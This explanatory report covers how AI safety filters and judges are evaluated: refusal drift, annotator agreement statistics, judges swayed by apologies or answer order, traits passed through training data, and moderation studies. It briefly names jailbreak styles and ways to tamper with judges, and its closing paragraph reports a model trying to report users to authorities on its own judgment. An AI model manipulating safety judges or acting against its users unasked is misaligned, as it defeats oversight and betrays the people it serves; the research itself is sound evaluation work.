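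To check whether chance could explain the abortion refusals, the team ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular monitoring. The model's behavior probably did change, because refusal rates this high should have shown up in earlier runs. But the team had no set of 100 runs from before September to compare with, and its results show that a single run can be misleading near the boundary.

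GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. Dai and colleagues take this as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less, but the drop may have more to do with long texts than with sensitive subjects. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in 70 per cent of its refusals, and GPT-5 did so in 5 per cent. Without those cases, both models refused a little over 1 per cent of pages. The stated reasons may be false, however, since GPT-4.1 called a page on the persecution of Uyghurs too long but repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

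Of the flags from OpenAI's moderation service, 81.5 per cent were for violence. The service flagged a biographical page that describes the car crash in which Joe Biden's first wife and daughter died, although OpenAI's description of the category excludes neutral accounts of violence in context. In this case, the boundary differed from the published definition even without drift.

A platform that runs an open-weight model can keep the same version indefinitely. One that rents a model can check each update by running a fixed set of posts several times and comparing the verdicts. Outsiders who want to monitor several companies would pay much more. Dai and colleagues estimate that running each query once a week for a year on DeepSeek and the two GPT models would cost between $11,180 and $14,300. Repeating every query 100 times would raise the cost above $1 million, so an outside group can usually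 afford repeated runs only for pages it already suspects.

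## How often human and model annotators agree on safety labels

Comparing models with one another can show that a boundary is unstable, but not where people would draw it. Researchers therefore often have people and models label the same items and count how often the labels match. They call each labeler, human or model, an *annotator*. They often use a high match rate to justify letting a model label items alone.

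### Why 92 per cent agreement can be poor

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. In most real traffic, nearly every item is safe, so two annotators who rarely flag anything will agree on most items, even if they choose which ones to flag at random.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce if each annotator gave out the same number of "unsafe" labels at random:

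kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 items from a mostly safe collection and 100 from one split evenly between safe and unsafe items.

| | Mostly safe | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both label it safe | 90 | 46 |
| Both label it unsafe | 2 | 46 |
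| Only the first labels it unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second labels it unsafe | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected agreement | 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

In the mostly safe collection, the annotators flagged ten items between them, but both flagged only two of those. A platform that replaced one annotator with the other would block mostly different posts, despite their 92 per cent agreement.

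Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how common unsafe items are. If two annotators each catch 95 per cent of unsafe items and wrongly flag 5 per cent of safe ones, with independent mistakes, their kappa is 0.81 when half the items are unsafe but only 0.45 when one in twenty is. The annotators are equally skilled in both cases, so ranking two labelling teams by kappa makes little sense if they worked on different collections.

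Some researchers report an adjusted kappa that ignores how common each label is. With two labels, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, so both columns of the table would score 0.84. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses this version for three experts who agreed 92.6 per cent of the time but had low ordinary kappas because most items belonged to the class "correct". For a safety filter, the adjustment hides disagreement about the rare items that matter most. Publishing the four counts would let readers see that disagreement.

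*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more annotators by averaging agreement over every pair. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to check the labels for a test of its safety judge. In this judge, one model argues that a chatbot's answer breaks a policy, another defends the answer and a third decides. Three people labelled nine sets of answers, most of them produced by jailbreak attempts. Three of the sets show how hard the results are to interpret.

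| Set of answers | Unanimous labels | Fleiss' kappa | Implied share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (the model plays an unrestricted character) | 92% | 0.527 | 6% |
| DrAttack (the request arrives in harmless-looking pieces) | 87% | 0.826 | 47% |
| Puzzler (the attacker gives clues instead of asking) | 64% | 0.475 | 35% |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other two if all three people labelled every answer. The annotators were unanimous more often on DAN than on DrAttack, yet DAN has a much lower kappa because nearly all its answers got the same label. They disagreed most on Puzzler, splitting on 36 of its 100 answers compared with 8 for DAN. Even so, the two kappas are close, and the paper calls both "moderate".

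The paper's average kappa of 0.786 is also too high. It includes two sets with a perfect 1.000, but the accuracy results imply that every answer in one set was safe and every answer in the other was unsafe. Expected agreement is then 100 per cent, so kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The other seven sets average 0.72.

### How consistent people are

A model can't be expected to match human labels perfectly, because people disagree with each other and with their own earlier answers. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg asked 30 people whether various things belonged to everyday categories. People were consistent about clear cases, but 16 said that a stroke is a disease and 14 said it isn't. When asked again a month later, 11 changed their answer about strokes, and 8 changed their answer about whether a pumpkin is a fruit.

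On the question about strokes, a participant's first answer predicted the second only 63 per cent of the time. It would be unfair to fault a model for doing no better. Safety researchers could easily measure how consistent their annotators are by giving them some of their old items again after a few weeks. Otherwise, when a model and a person differ on a borderline item, nobody knows whether the person would have given the same label on another day.

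People also differ from one another, and small panels can hide their disagreement. If the public splits 60 to 40 on an item, three randomly chosen annotators will still all agree 28 per cent of the time. The DICES dataset avoids this problem by having 123 people rate each of its 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot. It also records the annotators' age, gender, education and ethnicity, and includes a reference label from safety experts.

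### Inferring an annotator's unstated policy

Agreement statistics don't explain why annotators differ. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by using each annotator's labels to work out the rules they seemed to follow.

Two OpenAI models and three from Alibaba's Qwen family labelled chatbot answers about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The answers came from BeaverTails, a public collection with human safety labels. Each pair of models disagreed on between 10 and 20 per cent of the answers. BeaverTails comes without detailed labelling guidelines, so the labels depended largely on each model's own standard for what is unsafe.

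The paper adds that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data. Nobody did the relabelling. The paper extrapolates from the models' rate of disagreement because earlier studies found that people disagree about safety more than models do. That may be right, but a rate measured on drugs and weapons may not hold for insults or privacy.

To infer an annotator's policy, the team took three steps:

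1. GPT-4o read the texts and listed every word or phrase relevant to safety. After merging similar entries, the team had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. A program marked which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average.
3. The team fitted a simple formula to one annotator's labels. One version gives each concept a weight. The other produces rules such as "unsafe if A and B both appear, or if C appears".

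The resulting list shows which concepts lead that annotator to choose "unsafe", and comparing two annotators' lists shows where they differ. This method doesn't require asking annotators for their reasons, which people and models often report inaccurately.

As a check, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another. The inferred policies showed this difference correctly, although a difference this large should be easy to detect. The method did less well at reproducing ordinary labels. The abstract gives an accuracy of over 80 per cent, but the formulas correctly predicted between 71 and 83 per cent of the models' labels on BeaverTails, depending on the model and version. For Qwen3-4B, the formulas identified only 47 per cent of the texts the model labelled unsafe, so they missed much of its policy.

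The formulas also can't represent exceptions directly. Each concept can only count towards an "unsafe" label, because the team reasoned that it is easier for people to describe what makes a text harmful than everything that makes it harmless. Suppose an annotator forbids discussion of mustard gas except in medical questions. The formula can't learn that the word "patient" makes a text safer. At best it can learn combinations that this annotator always forbids, such as mustard gas with a recipe.

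Applied to the people in DICES, the method turned up disagreements that the team sorts into three causes, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in doing the task | Annotators marked a reply unsafe because the user was offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot | Clearer instructions and quality control |
| Ambiguous policy | The chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, and the policy doesn't settle whether that is enough | Clearer policy |
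| Different values | College-educated annotators thought it unsafe to suggest tea for a cough, while those with less education thought it safe | Deliberation about how to include different views |

This division is useful, but it relies on the researchers' judgment. The inferred rules show what annotators disagree about, and the researchers then judge why. The tea example could equally be a case of ambiguous policy, if nobody had specified whether a home remedy counts as medical advice. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because making a policy clearer often means choosing between values. They also warn against attributing the differences between groups to age or education.

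A majority vote erases these differences from the final label. The team suggests adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's policy, so that it covers everything any group considers harmful. But the inferred rules can only make the policy stricter, so a group that thinks it already blocks too much would gain nothing from being included this way.

### Agreement near the boundary

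*BabelSafe*, the multilingual test whose rules a model extracted from official policies, shows how much agreement depends on which items are included. Five models compared each item with a rule, and the team kept the item only if at least four models gave it the same label. Ten people then judged each item in a sample of 1,040, with the rule in front of them.

| Type of item | Human labels that matched the models' label |
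|---|---|
| Simple "seed" requests written from a rule | 88.1% |
| Requests reworded to sound professional | 82.8% |
| Harmful requests with extra text meant to fool a filter | 82.8% |
| Chatbot responses designed to lie near the boundary | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

The drop in agreement at the boundary is hard to see in the average because requests make up three-quarters of its weight. With the same rules and method, agreement would have been 88 per cent on a test of only seed requests and 73 per cent on a test of only responses. Judging how well a model handles disputed cases requires the figure for the responses, where more than one human label in four contradicted the official one.

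Even these percentages overstate the quality of the labels, since an annotator guessing between two options would match half of a balanced set. If half the sampled items were safe, 88.1 per cent would correspond to a kappa of 0.76, and 72.6 per cent to 0.45. The two figures of 82.8 per cent aren't equivalent. Every item with text meant to fool a filter began as a harmful request, so an annotator who marked everything as a violation would have scored 100 per cent on that row.

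Some of the mismatch on responses comes from individual slips, which a vote can remove. Most of the ten annotators agreed with the models' label for 82.7 per cent of the 260 sampled responses. For the other 45 or so, the vote was tied or went against that label, although at least four of the five models had agreed on it. Either the models or the people shared a misreading in these cases. The annotators needed no expertise, so their majority isn't necessarily right.

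The items the team discarded were probably even harder. The models could answer "ambiguous", but the people had to answer yes or no. The team dropped any item without four matching verdicts of safe or unsafe. This filtering makes sense when the goal is dependable labels, but it removes many of the cases that would show where the boundary is unclear.

There is often little evidence that borderline cases account for all the remaining disagreement. *IndicSafe* (2026), which tests chatbots in South Asian languages, found an average kappa of 0.64 between GPT-4o's safety labels and those of bilingual annotators. Kappa rose to 0.67 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" versus "unsafe". They concluded that borderline cases explain many of the differences, but a rise of 0.03 is weak support for this, because kappa remains well short of 1 even with partial credit.

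### When a model matches people as well as they match each other

If people are inconsistent, a reasonable standard for a model is whether it agrees with them as well as another person would. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 3, which it used to look for harmful content in other models' reasoning and answers. Three people and the two models scored 80 texts from 1 to 5 on each of 20 safety principles, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

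| Average kappa between | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.623 | 0.683 |
| A person and a model | 0.708 | 0.741 |
| Two models | 0.717 | 0.748 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models are a reliable stand-in for human judgment, and there is a good argument for this. Suppose two people each mislabel 10 of 100 clear items through inattention, independently of each other. They will agree on about 82 items, while a model that makes no such mistakes will agree with each of them on 90. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it makes fewer careless mistakes. In that case, replacing a tired annotator with a model would improve the labels.

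The 1,600 scores come from only 80 texts, though, so a gap of 0.06 or 0.09 could be chance. Many of the scores were also easy. A question about poisoning somebody's food clearly raises no intellectual property issue, and pooling all 20 principles raises measured agreement by including such cases. Agreement on whether a particular answer about poison violates a principle could be considerably lower.

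The *alternative annotator test* makes the standard more formal. It leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people. The model passes if it agrees better than the person left out in at least half of these comparisons. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses the test in a study of patterns inside language models. In one of its tasks, people had an average kappa of only 0.29 with one another, while the model averaged 0.44 with them. The model was clearly no worse than the people, but 0.44 is still weak agreement. Such comparisons are easiest for a model to pass where people agree least, which for safety labels is close to the boundary.

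The broadest evidence comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled texts from 14 published studies for features such as references to taxes or gun control. They had 13 models and 165 paid online workers do the same, using the same instructions. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The online workers agreed with the authors less than the models did.

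The models tended to disagree with people on the same texts that people disagreed about. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the models matched a person's label 89 per cent of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66 per cent when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's mistake, because the text or the instructions may allow more than one answer. In support, they rewrote the vague instructions for one task, and human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small ones did worse with the longer instructions.

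They also propose reporting a range instead of assigning every ambiguous text to a class. If 60 of 1,000 posts clearly break a policy and 40 are ambiguous, the share of forbidden posts is between 6 and 10 per cent. A company could report a filter's error rate the same way, so that readers could see how much of it depends on disputed cases.

This research supports replacing casual online workers with models more than it supports replacing trained experts. The three authors had no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. Nobody was trying to trick the annotators either, the way people try to trick safety filters.

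### Agreement on the wrong answer

A model can match human agreement and still be wrong, because annotators who make the same mistake also agree. If two annotators each mislabel 10 of 100 items, they agree on 80 if they mislabel different items and on all 100 if they make the same mistakes. Each is 90 per cent accurate in both cases. Two annotators who disagree on eight of 100 items have made at least eight mistakes between them, assuming each item has one correct label. They could also have made the same mistakes on any number of the other 92.

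Human and model annotators could easily make the same mistake about the nurse's question on cleaning mustard gas off skin. Three people without medical training might all label it unsafe because it names a chemical weapon, and a model that had learned the same association would agree with them. The filter would then block the nurse despite perfect agreement between the model and the human annotators.

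Models are likely to share mistakes with people, since they learn from human writing and often from human safety labels. They also share much of their training material with one another. In the *Chain of Risk* comparison, the two models agreed with each other slightly more than with people. The models may have learned the same tendencies, or they may only have made fewer careless errors than the people did. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't compare any label with a correct answer.

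The finding that people and models struggle with the same texts is open to a similar doubt. A text may divide annotators because it is ambiguous, or because it misleads many of them in the same way. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss shared mistakes, as with OpenAI's 2023 procedure. Nakamura and colleagues reduce this risk by having people label a random sample before the disputed texts. Suppose two models agree on 900 of 1,000 items and are both wrong on 45 of those. Checking a random 100 of the agreed items would find about five of these mistakes, if the checker knows the right answers.

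Human labels can also be wrong where a model is right. In one conversation from a public safety test, a chatbot recommended cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes, and the official label was "safe". CourtGuard marked the answer unsafe because it presented false information as fact. The model's label is clearly better. But Suleymanov and colleagues chose this example to show that their system can catch human errors, so it doesn't show how often the system is right when it disagrees with human labels.

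A legal expert also reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning in 33 cases about privacy and copyright, and agreed with 31 of them (93.9 per cent). This is more informative than agreement among people with no legal training. However, the expert read the system's reasoning before judging each case and could have been persuaded by it. Having the expert label the cases before seeing the system's output would have ruled this out.

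## Safety judges swayed by tone and style

A model can match human labels for the wrong reason. If most of the safe answers in a test begin with an apology, a model that only looks for apologies will score well, but it will also approve a harmful answer that begins with one. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether features like this sway *safety judges*, the models that researchers use to grade other models' answers.

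Changing the content in this way is one of three ways to move a boundary. Someone can also change the text of the policy, perhaps by planting web pages that influence a model drafting it. The third way is to influence the model that drafts the policy or judges the content, for example through its training data.

### The same answer with an apology

The study covered 11 judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge received a request and two answers and had to pick the safer one or call a tie. The 2,303 pairs of answers came from 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit material, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

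Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then introduced five *artefacts*, surface features that should not affect safety: an opening apology, an invented source, a closing offer of more help, a longer wording with the same meaning, and a swap in the order of the two answers. In the copy test, the judge compared an answer with the same answer plus the artefact, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the altered copy's share of wins minus the original's. In the contest test, they added the artefact to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate against another model changed.

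| Judge | Apology, copy test | Apology, contest (points) | Order, contest (points; positive favours the first answer) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 | −12 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49% | −8 | 0 | 62% |

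GPT-4 Turbo almost always rated the apologetic copy safer. This doesn't show how strong its preference was, because even a slight preference decides the verdict when two texts are otherwise identical. In the more realistic contest, the apology changed the results by at most 15 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. The apology also included a refusal that the rest of the answer contradicted, so some judges may have been misled by that false statement rather than influenced by the polite tone.

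Length mattered much less than many researchers had assumed. The longer wording changed no win rate by more than 2 points, and seven of the 11 judges leaned towards the shorter version in the copy test. Invented sources tended to count against an answer, by up to 8 points.

Repeating the test with randomness turned off changed 5.7 per cent of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and none of the smaller Mistral model's. Win rates moved by less than 1 point because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The apology pushed most verdicts in the same direction, so its effect did not cancel out.

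Overall, the judges agreed with the human labels 62 to 71 per cent of the time. The specialists who labelled the child abuse pairs agreed with each other 97 per cent of the time, while the best judge matched their labels on 78 per cent. Some of this gap may be because the human labellers had a detailed rubric and the judges didn't. Command R Plus resisted most artefacts, yet tied for the lowest agreement with the human labels.

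### Newer judges

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar test in which judges labelled single replies instead of choosing between two. They added fixed text before or after each of 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They also measured each judge's *noise floor*, the rate at which its verdict changed when it judged the same text again.

| Judge | Correct verdicts changed by the most disruptive addition | Noise floor |
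|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller model | 1.2% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o mini, which was also in the 2025 study, was still easy to sway, but most of the other judges' verdicts barely changed. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard are both purpose-built safety filters, so specialised training evidently doesn't guarantee resistance. GPT-4o mini's instructions already told it to judge content and not tone, but a shorter version, which told it to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful detail, cut its worst result from 19.9 to 1.7 per cent.

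The largest effects came from additions that made a misleading claim. Additions that changed only the tone altered 2.1 per cent of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7 per cent of Llama Guard 4's and at most 0.6 per cent of any other model's. Tone alone is therefore a minor problem for most of these judges, but Zhou and colleagues did not test any vendor's strongest model. The change in method also partly explains the fall in measured effects since 2025, because a verdict on a single reply is harder to change than a choice between near-identical copies.

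*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compares older and newer judges more directly, although they rated the quality of answers, not their safety. Swapping the order of two answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, beyond the changes produced by simply repeating the test. For five 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was at most 6%. The newer models' reactions to emotional language and invented citations had not weakened. However, an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, in which case marking it down is reasonable.

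The evidence on length is less settled. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no preference for longer answers in any of 21 judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers and got scores from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, a strong preference for the longer version, to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both papers concern answer quality rather than safety, so a company that wants to know how its own safety judge treats long answers will have to test it.

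### A new policy with the old verdicts

Rewording a policy without changing its meaning can change a few per cent of a model's verdicts. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found the opposite fault, that judges change too few verdicts when the meaning does change. They gave 13 judges two altered policies. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other forbade even neutral information on every listed subject. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15 per cent.

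The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one, so they were probably relying on what they had learned in training. They could follow an unusual rule if it didn't conflict with that training. When Alloula and colleagues declared only ball sports unsafe, most judges labelled every sports example correctly. Calling the two classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed under the altered policies.

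Verdicts are not always this resistant to changes in policy. In the earlier experiment on records of AI agents' actions, many did change when a strict policy was replaced with a lenient one. Resistance limits the damage someone could do by tampering with the policy's text, but it can also prevent the owner's rules from being applied, as when a model flagged a remark that the platform's rules allowed.

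### Traits that pass through training data

A drafter can influence a classifier openly through its labels. If it marks every mention of nerve agents as harmful, the classifier will learn to do the same, and anyone who reads the examples can see why. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to that trait. They called this *subliminal learning*.

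Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves an animal, such as wolves, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. A "student" model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about wolves.
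4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. The share rose to 50.4 per cent when the model was trained and tested with its default standing instruction ("You are Qwen..."), and to 97.9 per cent with an instruction that named ChatGPT instead. But it was only 12.9 per cent when the model was trained with the Qwen instruction and tested without it. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait disappeared when they retrained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added parameters. They concluded that LoRA causes the effect.

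Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute this because they observed transfer when they retrained a whole model. They also tested how far the effect depends on a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues had attributed the effect to shared starting parameters, which cause a student to move towards its teacher when it learns to imitate the teacher's output, whatever that output is about. They found no transfer between models with different random starting parameters.

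Tang and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's preference for an animal without sharing the teacher's base model, but the effect was much weaker. They ran many trials with small models and counted how often a student preferred the animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. This happened in 97 per cent of trials when teacher and student were copies of one model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points in those trials. It happened in 19 per cent when the two had different starting parameters and had read their training data in a different order, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

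Ordinary prose may carry traits further than numbers do. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple dataset of concise answers passed biases between model families. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases in the data.

None of these experiments measured a safety boundary, and a liking for wolves is much simpler than a view on which chemistry questions are dangerous. But the experiments do show that reading the training examples, or filtering them for suspicious words, can't rule out that a drafter has passed on something else. The risk is probably highest when a company uses the same base model for the drafter and the classifier.

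*Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges also favour student models trained on data that they or a related model wrote. A company that uses one model both to write a classifier's examples and to grade the result may therefore get an inflated score, even if nobody intended it.

### What each defence can detect

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried three panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best panel combined models from different families. Command R Plus resisted most artefacts, while Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B favoured answers in opposite positions. The panel was much steadier than a typical single judge, though apologies and answer order still affected it. It agreed with people 70 per cent of the time, no better than its best member. The researchers chose its members using results from the same data, which probably makes the panel look better than it is.

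Panels help less than their size suggests because the members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth roughly this many independent judges:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a correlation of 0.60 between GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 pairs of answers from a safety dataset, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, below their average individual accuracy of 71 per cent. Adding five weaker open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from about 2.0 to 3.1 independent judges and its accuracy from 67 to 71 per cent.

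Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same pattern on a task unrelated to safety, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The votes of nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

If someone tampers with one judge on a panel, its verdicts will start to differ from the others'. The operator can detect this only by recording dissents, because a majority vote alone hides them. If several judges learned from the same tampered data, they may all agree.

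*Repeated judging* mostly detects noise, because a judge with a built-in bias, accidental or deliberate, will usually repeat it. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o mini's worst result fell only from 19.9 to 18.2 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors that the judges share. Running the same set after every update can also reveal tampering, if it includes the kind of case affected. If tampering alters one verdict in 100, a random set of 100 examples has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no affected case, and a set of 300 has about a 5 per cent chance. Both sets would almost certainly miss tampering that affects only a rare phrase. The labels also need checking, since people who reviewed benchmark labels for Zhou and colleagues disagreed with about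 8 per cent of them.

An operator can test a safety judge by making an irrelevant change to a text, such as adding an apology, and comparing the verdicts before and after. This requires no correct labels, because the change should not affect the verdict, whatever it is. The operator only has to subtract the verdict changes that would occur from running the judge again on the same text. The test can reveal both planted and accidental weaknesses, but somebody has to think of the right change to try. It also misses any error that the change does not affect. For example, a judge that wrongly blocks the nurse's question about mustard gas both with and without an apology passes the test.

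These checks can't show whether a bias was deliberate, because a judge that picked it up by accident may give the same verdicts as one that somebody sabotaged. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of which model wrote the training data, who altered the data or the judge, and when.

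## Moderators, experts and the public as validators

Checking a safety judge for bias requires some labels that people trust. In an online community, the obvious people to supply them are the moderators who already enforce the rules. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that a model given only the written rules misses much of what moderators do, such as discussing hard cases with each other, hearing appeals and reinterpreting rules as the community changes. If a model takes over, volunteers may lose the knowledge they gained by applying the rules, and may start wording rules to suit the model instead of the members. The paper concludes that models should only assist human decisions. It is a short position paper with no experiment, but studies of the discussion site Reddit support parts of its argument.

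### What moderators know that the rules leave out

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write and enforce their own rules. Some rules explicitly leave decisions to the moderators' judgment. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (2026) quotes a Minecraft subreddit rule that excessive self-promotion may be removed "at the discretion of the mod team". Neither a person nor a model can tell from that wording how much self-promotion is excessive.

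*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the written rules help a model predict which comments moderators removed from 97 subreddits. ChatGPT had an average F1 score of 0.70 when given only the subreddit's name and 0.68 when also given the official rules. A small model trained on each subreddit's past removals scored 0.81. The removals date from 2016 and 2017, so some rules may have changed before the researchers collected them, which would make the rules look less useful than they were. The rules did help in some subreddits, such as fantasy football, where ChatGPT's score rose from 0.32 to 0.48, although the trained model scored 0.82.

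The trained models also revealed some unwritten standards. In the politics subreddit, the phrase "do you speak english" was a strong sign that moderators would remove a comment, because users were accusing each other of being Russian spies. A newcomer who had read only a civility rule would probably not know that.

Showing a model similar past decisions can supply some of this knowledge. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two models that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. For comments from six large subreddits, the model Jev correctly chose the broken rule or "no rules broken" 53 per cent of the time when given only the rules, and 65 per cent when also given five past cases. The other model, Laya, fell from 38 to 37 per cent. On a test with more communities, Jev scored 54 per cent with past cases, and GPT-5.2's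 best published score was 58. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50. Past decisions also pass on any bias or inconsistency in them.

Moderators often disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits. They counted a case as disputed if one moderator, human or automated, had approved an item and another had removed it. About one action in seven belonged to a disputed case.

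Nearly half of the disputed actions involved a bot, usually one that had removed a comment that a person then restored. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for a banned topic matched "tren". But moderators rarely reversed removals of comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot", which a filter had caught for the word "idiot". An undisputed decision may therefore be one that nobody reviewed.

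When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one reversing it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting novices, but the gap is small, and senior moderators may simply have had the authority to overrule junior ones.

The researchers also gave six language models each subreddit's description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on decisions people had made without dispute, but only 0.51 on disputes between people, where guessing would score about 0.5. This suggests that a model can't predict how moderators will settle the cases they find hard. It doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the reference answer was whichever decision came last. Most of the subreddits were political or controversial, so disputes may be less common elsewhere.

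### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Moderators know their own community, but the users of a general-purpose chatbot don't share one. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 attempt to ask the public instead, though the aim was a constitution for training a chatbot's general behaviour rather than for a filter.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because others had sent off-topic remarks in a pilot. Participants used a platform called Polis to vote on proposed rules and add their own, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes.

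Three steps turned the statements into a constitution:

1. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.
2. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and the team selected statements that both groups supported.
3. The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. For example, three statements against racism and sexism became one principle.

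The result had 75 principles, according to a comparison of the two constitutions by Anthropic (2023).

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, the full paper on the project, explain how the second step measured support:

consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90 per cent support in both groups scores 0.81, while one with 99 per cent in one group and 60 per cent in the other scores 0.59. The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85 per cent support in each group. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team went down the ranking until it also had 95, rather than deciding how much agreement a rule needs. If the company's constitution had contained more ideas, statements with less support would have been included.

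Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also removes the questions the groups disagree on. A statement that put the common good above individual rights failed, and so did one that put individual liberty first. A safety filter has to decide disputed cases, so a list of points nearly everyone agrees on is little help.

The first step also removed questions that later mattered. The organisers excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot could not report anything. He and colleagues point out that, less than two years later, researchers found Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it judged their conduct seriously immoral.

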